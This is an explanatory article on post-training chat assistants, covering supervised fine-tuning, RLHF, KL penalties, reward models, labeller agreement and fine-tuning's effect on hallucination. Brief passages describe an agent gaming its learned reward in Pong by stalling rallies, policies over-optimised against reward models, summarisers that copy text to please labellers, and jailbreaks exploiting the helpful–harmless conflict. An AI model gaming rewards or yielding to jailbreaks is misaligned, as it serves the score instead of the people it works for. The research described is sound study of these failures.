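# Tuning Chat Assistants to Human Preferences with Supervised Fine-Tuning and RLHF, and Measuring the Result

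## What a chat assistant is made from

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that developers have trained in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from web pages, books and code, trillions of words in all. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and stops when the answer is complete. Developers used two post-training methods to make the first generation of assistants. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to produce answers that receive high scores, which predict what people would prefer.

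### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text: a common word is often one token, a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

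p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable.

Nothing in this procedure favours answering a question. Questions on the web often appear in lists, such as quizzes and exam papers, where the most likely continuation is another question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020, behaved this way. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) explains that GPT-3 had learned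 to predict the next word of internet text, not to perform the user's task. In a sample from that post, GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows GPT-3 responding to a question about a piece of code with four multiple-choice options, as if it were writing an exam. This is only a tendency, since the paper also reports that GPT-3 answers the same question about half the time.

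A base model may also give the right answer and then continue with irrelevant text. Lambert prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, but went on to produce text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

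### A dialogue as a prompt

A base model continues documents, so one way to get an assistant is to give it a document in which an assistant speaks next. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations between people and a polite, helpful, accurate AI, about 4,600 words in total. The team put these before the user's question, and the model wrote the assistant's next turn. It would then have gone on to write the user's reply too, so the software cut the text off at the label that opens a human turn.

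Prompting the model with 14 example conversations produced a crude but usable assistant without changing any parameters. None of the conversations contained a refusal, but the character they showed was enough to make the model often steer away from harmful requests. Using only one example conversation gave worse results. When the researchers had people chat with two models at a time and pick the better reply, they left out models with no prompt, which would rarely have kept to the dialogue format.

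Newer base models can start from a shorter prompt, presumably because the web now contains so many conversations with assistants. The LessWrong post *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant* gave the base version of DeepSeek v3.1 one line announcing a conversation between a human and an assistant such as "Claude-5", and collected 50 continuations for each of three assistant names.

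Prompting has drawbacks. The 14 conversations took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens the Anthropic models could process at once. A prompted model is also imitating text, and Askell and colleagues worried that it would copy the manner of an honest expert without the substance, for instance by implying that it could book a flight. To move beyond imitation, developers have to change the model itself, which requires a way to tell it which answers are better.

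### Policy, reward, reference model

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The **policy** is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers, where π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. A whole answer counts as one action.

The **reward** is a single number that rates that answer. In a video game, the reward is the score. Nobody can write down a rule for scoring letters of condolence, but most people can say which of two letters is better. Developers therefore collect such judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them.

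The **reference model**, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model. It is used to keep the policy from moving too far from where it started. The reward model only approximates human opinion, so a policy optimized for its score without restraint can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly.

Developers measure the drift with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture, defines it as the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities, taken over answers that the policy produces. As a sum over all possible answers:

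D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a long one and a short one, and the reference model gives each half the time. After some training the policy gives the long answer 80% of the time. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

The KL divergence would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. It would be 0.637 if the policy gave the long answer 99% of the time, and only ln 2, or about 0.693, if the policy never gave the short answer.

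If the reference model gives the long answer 99% of the time and the short one 1%, and the policy gives each half the time, the divergence is 1.614. So the divergence rises little when the policy drops an answer that the reference model often gives, but rises a lot when the policy often gives an answer that the reference model almost never gives. This asymmetry is useful because reward models are least reliable on strange answers. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, which makes too many possible answers to sum over, so developers sample answers from the policy and average the log-ratio. During training they multiply the divergence by a weight β (beta) and subtract the result from the reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

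### The three stages

Ouyang and colleagues used the classic three-stage recipe to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. First, paid labellers write demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce them. Next, labellers rank several model-written answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model on the resulting pairwise comparisons. In the third stage, the SFT model becomes the policy. It answers a fresh set of prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with high scores, minus the penalty for straying from the reference model, become more probable. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for the first stage, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. Developers can then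 collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the second and third stages.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Learning from human judgements is older than chat assistants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can neither demonstrate nor put into a formula. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained against it. With 900 choices, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips. On eight standard robotics tasks, a policy trained on 700 choices did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The method was practical because people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The experiments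 also gave an early warning of how such training can fail. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For simple matters of style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where 60,000 comparisons produced what the researchers called "smart copiers", models that lifted whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because some labellers checked accuracy by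 looking for copied text, but they did not prefer them to the article's first three sentences.

The next attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), trained models to summarise Reddit posts and put much more effort into the labellers. The researchers trained the labellers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement, until the labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the advantage came from length, since the tuned models had learned to write longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length accounted for about a third of the gap between human feedback and supervised training.

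With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to anything a customer might type. They hired about 40 labellers, took most of their prompts from users of OpenAI's service, and tuned GPT-3 at three sizes. Labellers preferred the answers of the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred the tuned one 85% of the time (±3 points). That figure fell to 71% when the researchers put a few worked examples before GPT-3's prompt, so some of the margin came from GPT-3 handling the format poorly.

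Neither the choice of labellers nor the choice of test prompts seems to explain the result, though both could have favoured the tuned models. The labellers who judged the models had also supplied the training data, but new labellers who had taken no part in training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from people who were already using earlier InstructGPT models, but results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

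ChatGPT followed in late 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with changes to the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. OpenAI also started from a newer base model, from the GPT-3.5 series.

This process is now out of date, but it remains the best documented because the leading laboratories no longer publish theirs in full. Lambert describes a 2026 pipeline that still uses demonstrations and preference training, and adds large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The pipeline also trains models to work through long tasks with tools. Some laboratories train a separate specialist model for each domain, then distil them all into one model.

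### A puzzle about measurement

According to figures from Ouyang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that this tuning could teach the model little that was new and mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

Results on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known short answers, fit that account. On several reading comprehension and translation benchmarks, the tuned model still scored a little below the GPT-3 it came from, but people who saw the two models' answers side by side chose the tuned one 85% of the time. We can't tell from either result alone whether the benchmarks fail to measure something users need or people preferred the tuned model for reasons other than ability.

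## Supervised fine-tuning on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model with the same objective as pretraining, but on conversations in which an assistant answers well rather than on web pages. All the conversations follow one fixed format.

### The chat template

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so software converts the conversation into that form using a set of rules called the chat template. The template gives each message a role, usually "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for what the person types or "assistant" for the model's replies. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends.

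The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter in the web edition of Lambert's textbook, *The RLHF Book*, gives an example in which the system message asks for a chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes an opening marker, the word "system", the system message and a closing marker, then formats the question the same way. It ends with an opening marker and the word "assistant". The model generates tokens from there until it produces a closing marker, and the software then stops. Unlike a base model that has only been given a prompt, a tuned model ends its own turn, because every answer in its training data ends with the closing marker.

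The format takes little training to learn. In an exercise that accompanies the book, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred updates on human-written examples, it answers concisely and then stops.

### The loss and the update

Each training example consists of a prompt x and a demonstration y with n tokens. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the demonstration's tokens, also called the cross-entropy:

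L = −(1/n) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the demonstration has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the closing marker. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is

(0.693 + 0.223 + 0.105) / 3 = 0.341

The model reads the prompt, but only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. Developers call this masking the prompt. Without masking, the model would also learn to write users' questions, and this would often be most of what it learned, because many prompts are longer than their answers. In InstructGPT's data, the prompts that labellers wrote averaged 437 tokens, and the answers to them averaged 38.

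The training software then calculates how the loss depends on each parameter and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. At each position, the upward push on the demonstration's token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. In the example, the push is 0.5 for "Paris", 0.2 for the full stop and 0.1 for the closing marker, so the model learns most from the token it gave the lowest probability. If a few such steps raise the probabilities to 0.6, 0.85 and 0.92, the loss falls to 0.252 and the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.36 to 0.47. The steps are usually much smaller than in pretraining. According to the RLHF Book, the peak learning rate, which sets the step size, was 30 times lower in SFT than in pretraining for the OLMo 2 models.

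When a conversation has several assistant messages, developers can train on all of them or only on the last. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from JetBrains, describes both. The variant that answers directly learned from every assistant message, while the one that reasons before answering learned only from the last. For the reasoning variant, the team therefore turned each long conversation into up to five examples that ended at different points.

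### Who writes the demonstrations

For InstructGPT, labellers wrote the answers and 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set. The other 1,430 prompts came from customers. Ouyang and colleagues needed labellers' prompts to get started, because customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Labellers would also write one instruction with several worked examples, and software would turn it into several prompts by drawing different sets of examples. That is probably why the prompts were long and the answers short. Half the answers to labellers' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

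Logged conversations are a cheaper source of example answers. In 2023, academic researchers released Vicuna, a chatbot they had fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a public website. ChatGPT had already answered real users' prompts in these conversations, so the researchers did not have to pay anyone to write examples.

Open recipes now often keep the users' prompts but have a newer model write the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 2.15 million SFT prompts for the version that answers without long reasoning. About 302,000 come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The team replaced answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a pipeline for chat data in which models do nearly everything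 after the first prompt. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, writes several answers, a reward model picks the best, and GLM-5 then writes the user's follow-up question.

The datasets have grown as a result. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) reports 3.16 million examples for a model small enough to run on a phone. According to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), the largest open collection of post-training data is the one for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron, with more than 40 million samples. Much of this data is maths, code and tool use. For chat alone, far less can be enough. LIMA, a 2023 model, did well with 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The RLHF Book says a good general model needs around a million prompts, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that.

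The choice of teacher also matters, though how much is unclear. When NVIDIA used DeepSeek V4 Pro as the main teacher for reasoning, its student model largely stopped improving after one pass through the data. A later student taught by Kimi K3 kept improving over several passes. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) suggests that Kimi's reasoning is denser, so a smaller student needs to see it more often. But the two students were different models, so the teacher may not fully explain the difference.

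Training on model-written answers can also pass on unwanted details. The Olmo team removed answers that mentioned other developers, since the student model would otherwise copy the teacher's name. A model can misidentify itself even without such copying. Early versions of Mellum 2 consistently introduced themselves as an assistant from Google, although the *Mellum2 Technical Report* says that no Google model wrote any of the data. The developers fixed this by adding a small set of dialogues in which the model gives its own name, each repeated three times.

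### Why the loss is a poor guide to quality

Developers usually hold back some demonstrations and track the loss on them. When this validation loss starts to rise, the model has begun to memorise its training answers, and the standard advice is to stop. Ouyang and colleagues found that validation loss rose after one epoch (one pass through the data), but they trained for 16 epochs because longer training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They chose the final SFT model using the reward model's scores on held-out prompts instead of the validation loss.

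The two measures can disagree because the loss measures only the probability the model gives to the labeller's exact wording. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, and labellers write each of them half the time. A model that also gives each half the time has a loss of 0.69 on the whole answer. A model that gives one answer 99% of the time and the other 1% has an average loss of 2.31, though users would find its answers just as good. Something like this may have happened with InstructGPT, since repeated passes over a small dataset tend to make a model more confident.

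A serious fault can also have little effect on the loss, because all tokens are weighted equally. Suppose the accuracy of a 200-token answer depends on one date. If the model's probability for the correct year drops from 0.9 to 0.05, it will nearly always get the date wrong, but the average loss will rise by only 0.014. Slightly better predictions of the labeller's phrasing elsewhere in the answer would offset that increase.

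Later teams have much more data and make fewer passes over it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports the best results after about 1.5 epochs, and the Olmo team trained for two. The Olmo team chose between versions of the model by comparing benchmark scores and then reading the answers to a set of informal test questions.

### What imitation leaves out

SFT treats one good answer as the only right one. Each update lowers the logit of every token other than the demonstration's, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. If a demonstration begins with "Start" and the model gave "Begin" a probability of 0.3, the update lowers the logit of "Begin" 300 times as much as that of a nonsense token with a probability of 0.001. This does not ruin the model, because the good alternatives are the target in other demonstrations. But no single example distinguishes an acceptable alternative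 like "Begin" from nonsense.

Demonstrations also don't include bad answers for comparison. An experiment in *Olmo 3* suggests how much this can matter. The team started with a model that had already been through SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further training on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model that averaged 83.2, lowered its score to 64.5. The team then returned to the original model and paired the same answers with much worse ones from a tiny model, Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair, raised the score to 72.9. The team guesses that Qwen3 32B's answers were no longer good enough to be worth copying, but that the contrast with worse answers still taught the model something. The experiment changed the training method as well as the data, so the contrast may not explain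 the whole difference.

A model trained on demonstrations also learns whatever habits they contain. This is a particular problem with long records of a model at work, because a record can end in success and still include bad practice. For its software-engineering data, the Nemotron 3 Ultra team removed records in which the model edited code without running a test, repeatedly edited and tested without making progress, or left debugging statements in the final version.

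Finally, SFT gives the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from what it has written itself. If it makes a mistake on 1% of tokens, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and polished demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover.

Developers partly make up for this by including mistakes in the data. Some of the conversations for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* deliberately contain earlier assistant messages that are not the best available, and the model trains only on the final, good one. *3DCodeFactory* (2026), which deals with agents that write code for 3D models, uses errors that occurred naturally. It masks the turns in which the agent's code crashed, but trains on those in which the agent found and fixed the fault.

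These are still mistakes that another model made. A fuller remedy is to train on-policy, on answers from the model being trained. NVIDIA did this in a later stage of training Nemotron 3.5 Super, using several specialist teacher models. The student writes an answer, and a teacher computes the probability of each token in it. Training then raises the student's probability for tokens where the teacher's is higher and lowers it where the teacher's is lower. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations that its own writing leads to.

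### Facts the model does not know

A labeller's demonstration may include a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining, such as the name of an obscure company's founder. Fine-tuning on that example trains the model to produce a name without any basis for it. Several researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, have therefore conjectured that such examples teach models to hallucinate, or make things up.

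Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S base model with short factual questions. They first asked the model each question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

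The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of them, and they did almost no harm. Over 50 epochs it learned them all, and got worse at other questions. With half the examples unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

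Both quantities are shares of the whole dataset, so if half the dataset is unknown facts, learning that half lowers accuracy by about four points. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy even on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. Accuracy stayed level when the training data contained only known facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

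Their next experiment, however, counts against the idea that the model simply learns a habit of making things up. They taught the model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have done similar damage. But with a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the identifiers. With 10,000 facts, partly realistic names caused a drop between those for the other two kinds. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which learning a new name disturbs what the model has learned about similar names because it stores them in similar ways.

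This explains how a model loses facts it had, but the conjecture was also about what a model does when it has no answer. The evidence favours the view that this behaviour is a learned habit. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and others in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that their training data had paired with unfamiliar examples. Their own results support this. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 before, so the model made far fewer errors but also withheld some answers it would have got right.

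Developers can also leave out the unknown facts. The Llama 3 developers matched their examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. But being too selective can reduce accuracy. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, training only on facts that the model always got right gave 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts that it sometimes got right gave 43.6%.

Developers who do want to teach new facts can use a method from Kaplan and colleagues, who froze a copy of the model early in training and penalised the model for drifting from the copy's predictions, much as RLHF does with its reference model. This reduced the loss of known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty.

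Ordinary training data seems to do less damage than these tests suggest. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, its accuracy on known facts first rose and then fell by 7.4 points, ending 2.6 points below the base model. With the penalty for drifting, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the base model.

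## Human comparisons and the reward model

Comparisons supply what demonstrations lack, a judgement of which answers are better than others. The reward model learns to predict these judgements.

### Why people compare answers instead of scoring them

People use scales differently, so marks out of ten, though simpler to ask for than comparisons, can be misleading. Suppose a strict labeller would give answer A 6 and answer B 4, while a generous one would give them 9 and 7. If the strict labeller sees only A and the generous one only B, A gets 6 and B gets 7, so B looks better even though both labellers would prefer A. A comparison avoids this problem because each labeller applies the same standard to both answers.

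Ratings carry information that comparisons lack. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people rate chatbot answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", partly because a rating shows how strongly someone prefers an answer. Ratings can also be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that rating is more demanding than comparing and that ratings are harder to compare between people.

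The PRISM ratings were noisy even within one person. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of scores that the same participant gave to nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Agree–disagree scales add a further distortion because people tend to avoid the ends and pick the middle (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, 2025).

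Comparisons and ratings can disagree for reasons other than noise. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose A over B yet rate B higher, so the preference researchers record depends partly on how they ask the question.

### How OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues recruited their 40 or so labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and marked the replies from 1 to 7. They looked for about 75% agreement and an average mark of 6. The law did not allow the researchers to hire by demographic group, so they also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

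Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 training prompts for this stage, and labellers wrote the rest. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers, most of them from SFT models. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. To save money, the team usually had only one labeller judge each comparison, so the data seldom show where labellers would have disagreed.

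The team wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims can conflict, such as when a user asks for something dangerous. Labellers put helpfulness first for the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation, since the researchers said this was what they really cared about. In the evaluation, labellers could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

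To put harmlessness first in training, the researchers would have had to teach the model to refuse some requests. They left that for later because applications carry different risks and a model might start refusing innocent requests too. The model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

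### How far labellers agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group who had not gone through the screening agreed 77.3% of the time. These levels are typical for such work. In the earlier project on summaries, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

To test whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out labellers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers it was trained on. Most of what it learned therefore carried over to other people, at least to those the same company had hired and instructed.

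Whether 72% is a good accuracy for InstructGPT's reward model depends on how labellers' disagreement is spread across pairs. If labellers split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them would agree 73% of the time, and a reward model that always predicted the majority choice would match a labeller's choice 84% of the time. If they were instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree about 73% of the time, but no reward model could match their choices more often than that. Most comparisons had only one label, so there is no way to tell whether InstructGPT's reward model was close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

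### From choices to scores

To learn scores from choices, developers need a formula that links the scores of two answers to the chance that a labeller picks the first. They nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies rankings of chatbots by public vote. It gives each answer a positive strength s and assumes that the odds of A beating B are s_A to s_B:

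P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An answer with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. The reward r is the natural logarithm of the strength, so s = e^r. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

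The model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1, and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1. People may not choose this way, especially when they judge different pairs by different qualities.

Training searches for the parameters that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. If r_w is the score of the winning answer and r_l that of the losing one, the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(r_w − r_l). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

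L = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

If the reward model scores one answer 1 point above another, it predicts that labellers will choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chooses that answer and 1.31 if the labeller chooses the other.

| Gap in reward | Predicted share choosing the higher-scored answer | Loss if the labeller chooses it | Loss if the labeller chooses the other |
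|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each update raises the score of the response the labeller chose and lowers the score of the other. The push is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, as in supervised fine-tuning. If the two scores differ by 1, the push is 0.27 when the labeller chose the higher-scored response and 0.73 when they chose the other.

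If 73% of labellers prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 point higher. The loss is 0.58 at that gap but 0.67 at a gap of 2, because the larger gap adds more loss from the 27% who choose B than it removes from the rest. The gap therefore reflects how consistently labellers choose an answer, which may have little to do with how much better that answer is. A spelling mistake that every labeller notices can produce a larger gap than a subtle error in medical advice.

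Only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 100 to every score would not change the reward model's predictions or its loss. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Doubling every score, however, would double the differences, and a predicted 73% chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another would become 88%. Labellers never compare answers to different prompts, so a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a tax calculation does not show that the poem is better.

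Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from an SFT model. They removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the model to output a single number for a given prompt and answer. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the policy with 175 billion, because it took less compute and training was sometimes unstable at the larger size.

The team first shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings together, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer in a ranking of nine appeared in eight comparisons. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt in one update solved this. It also saved computation, since the model had to process each answer only once.

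### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of labellers always prefer a short answer to a certain question and 40% always prefer a long one. The comparisons come out 60 to 40, and the loss is lowest when the short answer's score is higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The reward model has learned a slight preference for the short answer, though no one in either group has such a slight preference. It would have learned the same thing from labellers who were all nearly indifferent and chose the short answer six times out of ten. If everyone is nearly indifferent, it hardly matters which answer the assistant gives. But if there are two groups, an assistant that always gives the short answer will always give 40% of its users the answer they don't want. It would do better to ask users which they prefer, or to learn which kind of user it has.

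The average loss suggests that the reward model is missing information. Even at the best gap, the loss is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of a coin toss. A reward model that knew each labeller's group could bring it close to zero.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on applying to US colleges. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users each gain 1 point of benefit from this change and 20% each lose 10, the average user is 1.2 points worse off, even though 80% of the comparisons favour the change.

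With more than two answers, the result is harder to predict. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons from people who disagree ranks answers by Borda count, a voting score that here amounts to an answer's average chance of beating each of the others. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most labellers rank A first.

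That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But A would win if C weren't among the candidates. The method also gives labellers a reason to misreport their views. If the 60% falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on comparisons from Anthropic, in which some labellers had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The training input did not record which instruction applied. The predicted range was wide where the two aims conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, exploit this conflict. Lowering the scores of answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour a jailbroken answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling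 with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a similar reward model that predicts an average and a spread, trained on datasets in which several people judged each comparison.

### Whose preferences the data record

Most of InstructGPT's labellers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of these labellers, the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions, and the customers whose prompts they used, and don't claim that it reflects human values in general.

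The PRISM data suggest that a different group would have chosen differently. Kirk and colleagues recruited people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models, and many of the 8,011 conversations were about values or controversial subjects. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is chance, because rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot. But people also disagreed about answers to essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, so differences in what they asked do not fully explain the different rankings.

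No model suited everyone. In the representative US sample, people shown the most popular model alongside three others chose it at most 45% of the time. The researchers also simulated letting small groups pick one model for the whole country. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to get a model they liked less. When 100 white people chose, the average rating across the whole population was slightly higher than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off.

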